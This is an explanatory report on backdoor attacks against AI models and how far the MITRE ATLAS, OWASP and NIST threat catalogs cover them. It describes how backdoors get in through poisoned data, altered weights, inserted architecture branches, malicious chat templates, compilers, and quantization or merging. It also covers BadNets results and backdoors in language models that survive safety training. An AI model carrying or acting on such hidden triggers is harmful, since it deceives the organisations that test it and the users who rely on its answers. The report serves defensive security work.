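# Backdoor attacks on AI models that threat catalogs omit or barely mention

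## Backdoors, threat catalogs and the terms needed to compare them

A backdoor, or trojan, in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have shown that an attacker can hide one in a model's training data, its learned parameters, its architecture, or the compiler that prepares it to run on a particular chip. Security teams mostly plan their defences from threat catalogs, which are public lists of attacks or risks. The non-profit MITRE maintains one called ATLAS, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes several more. These catalogs list some of the backdoor attacks in the research literature, cover others only in general terms, and omit the rest.

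### Where a backdoor can enter

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer customer emails. Its engineers download an open model, one whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can copy. They test it, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and deploy it.

All of this is ordinary. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.67 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, on 28 February 2026. The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a fivefold rise in quantization in Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025. It also describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. The file our company downloads may therefore come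 from someone who had no part in training the original.

An attacker's earliest opportunity is the training data. By adding examples to it, an attacker can teach the model to give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The trigger might be a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in an email. An attacker who runs the training can also change the training procedure or set weights by hand.

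An attacker can also alter a model's architecture instead of its weights. The architecture is the fixed set of operations and connections that combine the model's inputs with its weights. Model files often store it as a computational graph, which lists each operation and how it connects to the others, and an attacker can add a branch that does nothing until the trigger arrives. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) points out that such a branch can survive even if the defender wipes the weights and retrains on clean data, because the malicious logic doesn't depend on the weights. The survey also covers compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a given processor. A malicious compiler adds its backdoor after the developers have finished their work, so a reviewer who reads the model's source code will not find it.

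A company can activate a backdoor itself by compressing a model. Quantization, a form of compression, rounds the weights, and many different sets of weights round to the same compressed model. An attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once somebody compresses it. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who cannot change the compression software or control when or how the user runs it. Compression here is an activation step, which is something the user does to a model that makes a dormant backdoor work. A trigger, by contrast, is part of an input. Some attacks need both, but the backdoors in this study need no special input once the model is compressed.

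Dardini and colleagues call the underlying weakness the validation-deployment gap, because the company deployed a different model from the one it tested. The gap exists only if nobody repeats the tests after compression, and they say they do not assume every organisation skips that step.

Our company might also merge models. Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training, for instance to add a language. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which a backdoor planted in one of the source models carries over into the merged model, and presents a new attack on the merged model's refusal to do harm. People also share adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a model for a task. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a backdoored adapter that takes effect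 when merged, even though the attacker has never seen the victim's training data and does not know how the victim plans to use the model.

The last step is fine-tuning, in which the engineers train the model further on the company's own emails. Poisoned emails could plant a new backdoor during this step. The engineers might also hope that fine-tuning removes an existing one, and researchers tested whether it does in the first well-known experiment on the subject.

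### The BadNets experiment

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a user who sends the design of an image classifier to an outside trainer and gets trained weights back. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she keeps some images aside, measures the model's accuracy on them and accepts the model only if it clears a bar. To get past her and still do damage, the attacker has to control two quantities:

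- Clean accuracy: the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

The user's held-back images contain no triggers. Her test measures clean accuracy and gives her no information at all about the attack success rate.

Gu and colleagues began with a standard network that classified handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They added altered, mislabelled copies of some images to the training set and retrained the network. The trigger was a small bright mark in one corner of the image. One set of attacks covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the original network's. A separate attack aimed to make the network read every triggered digit as the next digit up, and it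 did so on more than 99% of triggered images.

The next attack targeted a detector for US traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the model mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

| Model | Clean accuracy (average) | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
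| Backdoor, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A user who looked only at the averages would probably accept all three backdoored models. Checking each type of sign might make her hesitate over the bomb version, whose accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, but that drop would not reveal that stickers triggered the backdoor. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it shows that the trigger could work on a physical object as well as on an edited image.

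The third experiment is relevant to our company's fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model retrained from a US model without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%.

Some of that fall occurs because the sticker covers part of the sign. The model without the backdoor also did slightly worse on stickered images, at 70.2%. Compared with that figure, the backdoored model's 61.6% is a loss of under nine points, whereas the original attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, but in a much weaker form. When, before handing over the model, the researchers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy on triggered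 signs fell to 45.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%, which a user might notice.

Gu and colleagues note that the simplest way to build a backdoor would be to attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Their attacker could not do this because the user had specified the architecture, so the attacker had to put the backdoor in the weights. The company in our example lacks this protection because it downloads the architecture along with the weights.

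### What a threat catalog is for

No team can test a model for every published attack, and few teams read the literature. A catalog gives them a common list of attacks to plan for. ATLAS and the OWASP lists do this in different ways, and an attack's absence from ATLAS means something different from its absence from the OWASP lists.

ATLAS is a catalog of adversary techniques. According to MITRE (2023), it draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups, and its layout is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS separates tactics, which are an attacker's goals, from techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, including gaining initial access and evading defences (MITRE, 2026). Many techniques have sub-techniques. Each technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates*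 (2025) define as the level of evidence behind its use.

The users of ATLAS are mostly security professionals. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens and the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, for contributing to it. In CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, a team maps its AI system from data sources to deployment, checks which techniques apply and what controls already exist, and then has a red team (staff who play the attacker) try the most likely attacks. Auditors can refer to the same entries. According to the guide, ATLAS has over 100 techniques, but some are theoretical or niche, so teams should concentrate on what an attacker could realistically exploit in their own systems. As a reason to use ATLAS, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks says in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that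 teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or turn the work into box-ticking. But a team that works through ATLAS entry by entry will consider an attack without an entry only if someone on the team already knows about it.

OWASP's best-known list for AI is much shorter. It ranks ten risks to applications built on large language models, and OWASP calls it a "standard awareness document". The current edition, dated 3 August 2026, gives attack scenarios and suggested mitigations for each risk, and is intended for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers (OWASP, 2026). A developer might use it to decide what to fix first, or a security chief to explain spending priorities to a board.

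SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions) ranks first. The two headings closest to backdoors are supply chain risks, ranked fourth, and data and model poisoning, ranked fifth. OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition. But incident counts alone did not determine the order, since prompt injection has relatively few recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

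A ten-item list cannot give each kind of backdoor its own entry, so it means little that none of the ten titles mentions compilers. ATLAS contains many narrow entries, so an omission there needs more explanation.

### Four kinds of evidence and three kinds of absence

Four kinds of evidence help show which of the attacks researchers have described are missing from the catalogs, why they are missing, and whether that matters to a defender. Catalog documents show what MITRE or OWASP had written by a certain date, but not how well an attack works. A mathematical proof shows that a statement holds for every model that meets the proof's assumptions, though real models may not meet them. A controlled experiment shows that an attack worked on particular models under conditions the researchers arranged. Field observation shows that somebody found an attack, or signs of one, outside the laboratory.

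People easily mistake one kind of evidence for another. Dardini and colleagues prove that two models can behave differently before compression and still compress to the same model. A full-precision test therefore can't guarantee how the compressed model will behave. But the proof doesn't show that anyone can build a useful attack, and they needed experiments to establish that. In the field, a commercial scanner has flagged structures that look like architectural backdoors in models on Hugging Face. Childress and colleagues class them as suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

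"Missing" needs the same care, because it can describe three different situations.

An attack is unnamed if it falls within the catalog's stated scope but no entry describes it, either specifically or in broad terms. Checking this requires reading the full text, because an entry's title may not show everything it covers. For example, the text of OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry from the previous edition, discussed malicious adapters and model merging, which the title doesn't mention.

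A threat catalog may cover one attack specifically and another only through a general entry. ATLAS has a sub-technique for changes to a model's architecture, and its text describes a backdoor made by inserting an extra network into the computational graph, so ATLAS does cover that attack. The parent entry, on manipulating models in general, refers to malicious behaviour that appears only for "selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". That wording is broad enough to include a backdoor that activates when the model is compressed, but the entry does not mention compression, so a team reading it would have no particular reason to retest a model after compressing it.

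An attack may also be missing because it lies outside the catalog's scope. OWASP limits its list to applications that use large language models, so leaving out the 2017 attack on a stop-sign classifier is not a gap.

Any finding that a catalog omits an attack also needs a date. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, and MITRE last revised the general entry on manipulated models on 31 July 2026. A claim made in June about what that entry omits may therefore have been out of date by August.

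## What ATLAS and the OWASP lists say about backdoors in 2026

The July 2026 release of ATLAS lists four places where an attacker can plant a backdoor: the training data, the weights, the architecture, and the template that turns a user's message into the text a model receives. It has no specific entry for a backdoor that activates when somebody compresses or merges a model, or for a malicious compiler, though most of these attacks fit under a broader entry. It also doesn't cover whether a backdoor survives further training. The OWASP list for language-model applications has broader categories, and two of its ten headings cover nearly all of these attacks.

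MITRE (2026) publishes ATLAS as a single data file. Release 2026.07 describes 101 techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. "Absent" below means none of those descriptions mentions the attack, though a later monthly release may have added it.

### The ATLAS entries and their maturity levels

MITRE rates a technique Feasible, the lowest maturity level, if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It rates a technique Demonstrated if somebody has shown it working in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and Realized if attackers have used it in a real incident.

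| ATLAS entry | What it covers | Maturity level |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Changes to a model file or the components bundled with it | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Changes to the weights, made directly or through training | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) | Added or removed layers, extra processing steps, an inserted network | Demonstrated |
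| Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | Ordinary malicious code inside a model file | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | Changes to the templates and settings that build the model's input | Demonstrated |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Tampering with data, labels or feedback used in training | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Delivery of an attack through hardware, software, data or models | Realized |
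| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Adding the trigger to an input once the model is in use | Demonstrated |

The Realized label on Manipulate AI Model probably reflects malware in model files, so it isn't evidence that attackers have used backdoored weights in the real world. Of the entry's four sub-techniques, only Embed Malware is Realized. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a user opens them, so an attacker can use embedded malware to take over the computer without changing the model's answers.

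MITRE classes 18 of the 68 ATLAS case studies as incidents and the other 50 as exercises, and none of the 18 incidents involves a model that misbehaves when it receives a trigger. Two of them involve poisoned data. In 2016 users fed abusive messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay until it produced similar ones, and in 2020 somebody submitted mutated ransomware samples to the virus-sharing site VirusTotal. Neither attack planted a hidden behaviour for later use, so the Realized label on Training Data Poisoning isn't evidence of real-world backdoors.

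Three exercises come closer:

- Researchers inserted a malicious network into the models inside Android apps, and identified 54 apps on Google Play that were vulnerable to the attack.
- The security company Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it returned a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face.
- Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe put backdoors in the chat templates that accompany language models.

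Searching the file for "backdoor" also returns entries that have little to do with these. One is SesameOp, a conventional malware implant that received its commands through an OpenAI service. Another is an attack on coding assistants' rules files that makes the assistants write vulnerable code. Counting the ATLAS entries that contain the word would therefore overstate how much the catalog covers backdoors in models.

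### Weights, triggers and architectures

The Training Data Poisoning entry has the plainest description of a backdoor attack. In it, MITRE includes poisoning that can "embed backdoors activated by specific inputs" and notes that the behaviour may remain after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. The BadNets attacks on digit and traffic-sign classifiers fit this entry.

Poison AI Model covers more methods but describes the result less precisely. The attacker may edit weights by hand, train on poisoned data, fine-tune the model or interfere with training in some other way. The change may affect only certain categories, topics or facts, or it may make the whole model worse. The entry doesn't mention triggers, which MITRE describes separately under Insert Backdoor Trigger.

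That separate entry covers less than its title suggests. It concerns a "perceptual trigger" added to the data a model receives, and MITRE labels it as applying only to predictive AI, which includes image classifiers but not generative AI. A team that filters ATLAS for attacks on language models would therefore not find it. In the entry, MITRE also says that attackers use the technique together with Poison AI Model, but doesn't mention altered architectures, though the architectural backdoors described earlier can respond to triggers too.

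ATLAS covers architectural backdoors under Modify AI Model Architecture, an entry rated Demonstrated, although people sometimes list them among the attacks it omits. The entry covers inserted networks and cruder changes, such as removing a model's ability to recognise some classes or adding operations that waste computing power.

The entry omits Childress and colleagues' point that such a backdoor can survive retraining. A team that read only ATLAS might retrain a suspect model and assume the backdoor is gone.

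MITRE's defensive catalog, D3FEND, adds little for now. It links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects, or artifacts, that each attack touches. The D3FEND page for this technique, *Modify AI Model Architecture*, repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no artifacts, so it shows no inferred relationships to defences.

Modify Prompt Construction Logic is the newest of the four sub-techniques, dated 31 July 2026. Before a language model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a template that marks who is speaking and may add instructions. The popular GGUF file format stores this template alongside the weights. An attacker can edit the template so that it adds malicious instructions when a certain word, subject or context appears. This doesn't change the weights, so comparing them with the original developer's would find nothing wrong.

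The Pillar and Fujitsu researchers tested this attack on eighteen models from seven families and on four inference engines, the programs that run models. MITRE reports that the altered templates manipulated answers, redirected AI agents' tools, leaked sensitive data and inserted the attacker's code into generated software. The attack needs no training. ATLAS covers it in detail, with a sub-technique and a case study.

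### Attacks that ATLAS covers only in general terms

No ATLAS entry describes weights that turn malicious when somebody compresses them by quantization. The word "quantized" appears once in the descriptions, where MITRE explains that GGUF files contain quantized weights. The closest wording is the phrase "deployment conditions" in Manipulate AI Model. Poison AI Model also fits, since the attacker manipulates the weights. A related entry, Unsafe AI Artifacts, lists when a harmful file can take effect (when a user loads it, starts the software that runs it, or sends it a request) but does not include compression.

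ATLAS mentions **model merging** only in the title of a paper, which MITRE cites as an example of how to align AI agents. Publishing a poisoned model for others to merge would fall under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, added on 31 July 2026. Its sub-technique for models, which ATLAS rates Realized, covers altered weights, configurations and architectures. It describes how the attacker distributes the model but doesn't mention that the model may be harmless until somebody merges it with another.

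**Compilers.** No technique mentions a compiler. The nearest match is AI Software, a Realized sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise that covers training frameworks, inference engines, development tools and the packages they depend on. A malicious compiler belongs in that group, but the entry's examples are mostly compromised or counterfeit software packages, so a reader would probably think of malware that steals passwords. The entry doesn't suggest that a compiler could plant a backdoor in the model while leaving the computer untouched.

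**Further training.** The Model sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise describes our example company's situation almost exactly, and MITRE notes that the downloaded model may be compromised. The entry doesn't cover whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor. The mitigation on aligning generative models covers the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning removes good behaviour the model had learned earlier. ATLAS doesn't cover whether safety training removes bad behaviour that an attacker planted.

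No ATLAS description mentions backdoors that a defender cannot detect even by examining the model, although researchers have studied them. The entry Insert Backdoor Trigger notes that people may not notice a trigger in the input. The mitigation Validate AI Model recommends "testing for backdoor triggers" but does not mention any limit on what such tests can find.

**Reinforcement learning and robots.** ATLAS mentions reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, only as a way to align generative models. Training Data Poisoning, however, includes tampering with "feedback and data-collection processes", which is broad enough to cover an attacker who corrupts the rewards. ATLAS doesn't mention robots, but it covers attacks through the physical world, such as altering what a camera sees, and recommends combining independent sensors like radar and lidar. Combining sensors would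 help if an attacker fooled one of them, but not necessarily if the backdoor were in the model that interprets them all.

ATLAS's mitigations cover some of these attacks better than its techniques do. In AI Red Team, a mitigation added on 21 July 2026, MITRE advises organisations to repeat their tests when they change the system, its components or its deployment environment. A team that followed this advice would retest a model after compressing or merging it, even though the entry names neither step.

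Another mitigation, Verify AI Artifacts, is less useful here. It involves checking a file's cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. This catches tampering that happens after publication, but not a backdoor planted by the publisher, because the checksum will still match.

### The OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications has two headings relevant to backdoors, "Supply Chain" and "Data and Model Poisoning". Both fell one place from the previous edition as excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs) rose from sixth to third. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Invicti, Supply Chain now includes "artifact-trust failure" and Data and Model Poisoning "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". The first phrase plausibly covers a company that downloads a backdoored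 model, and the second an attacker who corrupts the company's fine-tuning. Both are too general for a developer to learn from them which steps can activate a dormant backdoor.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) described backdoors that leave a model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears. It also cited the Sleeper Agents paper, in which researchers deliberately trained language models whose backdoors survived safety training. ATLAS still doesn't describe that problem.

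The supply-chain entry in the same edition warned that attackers could exploit shared services that merge models or convert their formats, and that merged models could get past review. In those cases, someone tampers with the service or abuses the process of sharing models. The compression attack that Dardini and colleagues studied needs no such tampering. Someone who read the 2025 entry might avoid an untrusted conversion service and still activate a backdoor by compressing a model on their own machine.

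OWASP's other AI projects cover some of what its language-model list omits. The Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers older kinds of model, including image classifiers, and lists data poisoning, model poisoning and supply-chain attacks. It also lists transfer learning attacks, in which an attacker prepares a model that misbehaves after somebody adapts it to a new task. The list for agentic applications deals mainly with agents' tools, memory and permissions, so a backdoored model would come under its supply-chain heading. The OWASP AI Exchange, a longer guide, separates poisoned data from tampering in the developer's environment and from models that arrive already poisoned. These distinctions help a team work out whom it is trusting, but they classify attacks by where the attacker gets in, so a compression-activated backdoor would be grouped with any other poisoned download.

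The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025, AI 100-2, which covers backdoor poisoning and model poisoning in both predictive and generative systems. It cites research in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned a model or gave it safety training, and is more informative than ATLAS on that point. But it is a survey of the research literature with no maturity levels, and a security team would have to do more work to turn it into a list of tests.

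### Coverage of each attack

In the table, "named" means an entry describes the attack specifically, and "general" means an entry is broad enough to include the attack without describing it. The OWASP column uses the 2026 headings for language-model applications, with details from the 2025 edition where marked.

| Attack | ATLAS, July 2026 | OWASP language-model list |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | Named: Training Data Poisoning | Named: Data and Model Poisoning |
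| Backdoor placed directly in the weights | General: Poison AI Model covers the edit but not the trigger | General: Data and Model Poisoning |
| Backdoor in the architecture | Named: Modify AI Model Architecture | General: Supply Chain |
| Backdoor in the chat template | Named: Modify Prompt Construction Logic | General: Supply Chain |
| Backdoor added by a compiler | General: AI Software | General: Supply Chain |
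| Backdoor activated by compression | General: Manipulate AI Model | General: Supply Chain; 2025 edition discussed conversion services |
| Backdoor activated by merging | General: Manipulate AI Model | General: Supply Chain; 2025 edition discussed merging |
| Backdoor that survives fine-tuning or safety training | General: Poison AI Model; survival absent | General: Data and Model Poisoning; 2025 edition cited Sleeper Agents |
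| Backdoor that no efficient test can detect | General: Poison AI Model; undetectability absent | General: Data and Model Poisoning |
| Backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent | General: Training Data Poisoning | Outside scope unless the agent uses a language model |
| Backdoor in a robot's control model | General: Manipulate AI Model; robots absent | Outside scope unless the robot uses a language model |

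## How evidence rules and update processes decide what a catalog includes

ATLAS has an entry for malicious chat templates but none for backdoors that activate when someone compresses a model. MITRE's evidence rules don't explain the difference, because ATLAS accepts attacks that have worked only in a laboratory, and researchers have published compression attacks since 2021. The most likely explanation is that no ATLAS contributor has pushed for an entry, though the public record is inconclusive. Evidence rules matter much more in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of conventional cyberattacks, which excludes laboratory attacks. OWASP chooses its entries mainly by vote.

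| Catalog | Evidence needed | Who judges | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Use by real adversaries, with public references | MITRE | About every six months |
| ATLAS | Success in a research setting, or anything stronger | Probably MITRE | Monthly |
| OWASP language-model list | No minimum; a vote counts for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25% | Hundreds of practitioners | Third edition, August 2026 |

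### ATT&CK admits only attacks that adversaries have used

According to the contributor guidance in MITRE's *Contribute*, MITRE does not add hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept", or methods that only red teams have used. Anyone proposing a technique has to show where real adversaries used it, name the closest existing entries and explain how it differs from them. MITRE may still decline the proposal, because it prioritises common behaviour with clear public sources.

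The rule used to be looser. In a design paper for ATT&CK, MITRE (2020) also considered techniques with no reported use, such as those in newly published red-team research. It decided case by case, based on how useful a technique was and how likely adversaries were to adopt it. The paper has arguments for and against requiring reported use. Staying close to real incidents keeps out theoretical attacks that are too difficult or unrewarding for anyone to bother with. But adversaries do sometimes adopt published research, so some defenders will learn of a technique too late if it is added only after an incident.

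Published evidence of a backdoor attack could take a long time to appear, because an attacker has to use the backdoor, and the victim then has to notice behaviour designed to stay hidden, trace it to the model and publish the findings.

If ATLAS followed ATT&CK's current rule, it would lose most of its backdoor entries. Poison AI Model, Modify AI Model Architecture, Modify Prompt Construction Logic and Insert Backdoor Trigger are all labeled Demonstrated, which means nobody has recorded a real attack. Training Data Poisoning would probably stay because of the Tay and VirusTotal incidents, but neither involved a backdoor.

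AI attacks can still get into ATT&CK. MITRE's notes for version 20, released on 13 October 2026, list new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. Model backdoors could be added once someone documents a real attack that uses one.

### ATLAS labels the evidence instead

An early introduction to MITRE's *ATLAS* listed three sources for its techniques: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". By November 2023, MITRE's fact sheet mentioned only real attacks and realistic demonstrations. Purely academic attacks can still qualify, however. In September 2025 MITRE added the maturity levels to the ATLAS data, and the lowest, Feasible, is for academic work.

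The next level, Demonstrated, requires a more realistic test than Feasible. An attack with a 99% success rate on a small academic model is still only Feasible, while one that works half the time on a commercial product could count as Demonstrated. It isn't clear from the definitions whether a mathematical proof that an attack is possible, without an experiment, shows the technique "to work".

MITRE still adds techniques at the lowest level, Feasible. The data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains three Feasible sub-techniques, dated 30 March 2026, for running up a victim's computing costs. One of them, Resource-Intensive Queries, cites a 2020 paper on "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. An attack from an academic paper can therefore get its own entry without a red-team exercise, though this one was added almost six years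 after the paper.

The labels can also understate the evidence. ATLAS rates Infer Training Data Membership, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, as Feasible. Yet *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200, then used membership inference to separate real examples from made-up ones. ChatGPT is a realistic target, so Demonstrated seems to fit better. A maturity level is best read as the evidence MITRE has recorded so far, which may be less than the evidence that exists.

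With these labels, MITRE leaves part of the decision to the reader. ATLAS users can see laboratory attacks, which ATT&CK leaves out, and choose to ignore them. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity so that users can set priorities. A busy security team might reasonably set it to Realized, which would hide the same four backdoor entries that ATT&CK's rule would exclude.

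### Who proposes ATLAS entries and who approves them

Anybody can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter say new submission workflows have made this easier, but they do not say who accepts or rejects proposals. MITRE described its role in ATT&CK as collecting, prioritising and curating community submissions. ATLAS copies much of ATT&CK's design, so MITRE's staff probably decide what goes into ATLAS too.

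Much of the new material comes through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024 so that its member organisations could help build ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen partners for the phase that ended with the April 2026 update. Five are banks, most of the others are security, technology or consulting companies, and none is a university. That phase produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

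Partners tend to bring problems they have encountered or studied. In the project's first phase, according to Colter and colleagues, Verizon contributed the example of a user who repeatedly posts ways around the safety rules of new models. Standard Chartered pointed out that attackers who can edit a language model's weights can remove its safety behaviour. Researchers at another partner, the security company HiddenLayer, had hidden ransomware inside an image-recognition model. The last two examples involve tampered models, but neither depends on a trigger or activation step. None of the four techniques that the first phase added to ATLAS was a backdoor, and two concerned false information that language models invent.

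The partners also helped MITRE build a private channel through which trusted contributors have been able to exchange anonymised reports of attacks on AI systems since September 2024. This may matter for backdoors in future, because a bank that found one in a production model might tell its peers but would have little reason to tell the public.

Companies outside the partnership also contribute. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped write the ATLAS case study on SesameOp, malware that received commands through an OpenAI service. The company says the case inspired a new technique covering attackers' use of AI services. MITRE had also worked with Zenity on the agent techniques in the September 2025 release. These additions are useful, but they reflect what Zenity works on, and a company that compresses models might have contributed something different.

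MITRE publishes entries quickly once it accepts them, because its releases are monthly. Cunningham and Dotter report that by May 2026 the project had also helped produce the first ATLAS rapid-response report, a faster way to analyse new incidents.

### OWASP's vote and its incident records

OWASP ranks ten broad risks. For earlier editions, it relied on practitioners' judgement. In 2026, hundreds of practitioners still voted, but their votes made up three-quarters of the result and incident data made up the rest.

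According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Only 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to affect the decisions. The leaders kept the data's weight at a quarter so that one noisy year of incidents couldn't outweigh the practitioners' judgment.

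To see what this does to a risk with no recorded incidents, suppose that the vote and the incident data each give every risk a score from 0 to 1. OWASP may scale its scores differently, but the weights would combine them like this:

total = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

A risk with no recorded incidents can score at most 0.75. If voters give it 0.9, its total is 0.675. It then ranks above a risk with the highest possible incident score and a vote score of 0.5, which totals 0.625, but below one with the same incident score and a vote score of 0.6, which totals 0.70. In general, a risk without incidents outranks the most frequently recorded risk on the list if its vote score is more than a third of a point higher.

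The same effect appears in the real list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection ranks first but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti reports the opposite pattern for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap on the list. Misinformation finished seventh, two places higher than in the previous edition.

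OWASP doesn't exclude a risk for lack of incidents, but voters still have to consider it important. An obscure attack with a vote score of 0.1 and no incidents would total 0.075. OWASP's argument for prompt injection wouldn't help such an attack much, because it assumes that teams are already defending against the attack. A team that has never heard of compression backdoors isn't defending against them, so if it reports no incidents, either nobody has attacked it or it hasn't noticed.

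Incident records may also be a poor way to find backdoors. If a backdoored model gives a customer a dangerous wrong answer, the report might describe only the answer and the harm, since those are what people saw. A classifier could then file it under Misinformation. The 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't sort might include cases whose cause nobody established, although there is no particular reason to think any of them involved a backdoor.

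OWASP's formula ranks headings such as Data and Model Poisoning, but each entry's writers choose the examples under them, so the formula affects omissions less than it first appears to. The 2025 edition discussed model merging even though its ranking didn't use incident data.

OWASP also has less need than MITRE to distinguish one backdoor from another. Its main recommendation in 2026, according to ReversingLabs, is to assume that the model will be fooled and limit the damage it can do. If our example company prevents its email model from issuing refunds or reading other customers' records, it gets much the same protection whether a backdoor came from poisoned data, a compiler or compression.

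### Two backdoor attacks that ATLAS added

In the October 2021 release of ATLAS, MITRE added case study AML.CS0013, which covers the attack that inserted a malicious network into Android apps' models (MITRE, 2021). ATLAS was much smaller then, with 30 techniques and 15 case studies.

MITRE's data file dates the entry that best fits the attack, Modify AI Model Architecture, to 13 May 2021, five months before the case study appeared. MITRE has edited the entry since, most recently in May 2026, so the date doesn't prove that the original text described a backdoor. But it does suggest that MITRE had a category for altered models before it had this example.

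Researchers described the malicious chat template attack on GGUF model files in 2025 and published further work in February 2026. On 31 July 2026, MITRE created a sub-technique for it, AML.T0018.003. The same day, MITRE reworded the parent entry, Manipulate AI Model, which now mentions prompt-construction logic. It also revised the Training Data Poisoning entry.

Compression backdoors have been in the research literature since 2021, the year of the Android case study, but five years later they still have no entry of their own. The 31 July 2026 revision of ATLAS added the broad phrase "deployment conditions" to the entries where a compression backdoor would belong, without saying that compression could be one.

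### Why compression backdoors still have no entry

Slow releases can't explain why compression is missing. MITRE's update history lists fifteen updates between the Android case study and the end of October 2025, before the monthly schedule began, and any of them could have included it.

The **evidence requirement** doesn't explain it either. An attack that works in a published experiment meets the definition of Feasible, and MITRE was still adding Feasible techniques in March 2026. But evidence could affect how soon MITRE considers an attack. The Android researchers examined published apps, and the template researchers tested a range of models and inference engines. A security team can quickly see how such attacks might affect it, so MITRE may have given them priority.

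A more serious possibility is that MITRE left compression out on purpose, to keep its entries general. MITRE's design paper for ATT&CK gives three options for a newly discovered behaviour: a new technique, a new sub-technique, or a broader version of an existing entry. MITRE asks, among other things, whether defenders would need to detect or prevent the new behaviour differently. If not, it usually belongs in an existing entry. The paper's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. Although this is one of the best-known attacks on websites, MITRE covers it under the broader technique of exploiting public-facing applications, because the many variants call for similar defences.

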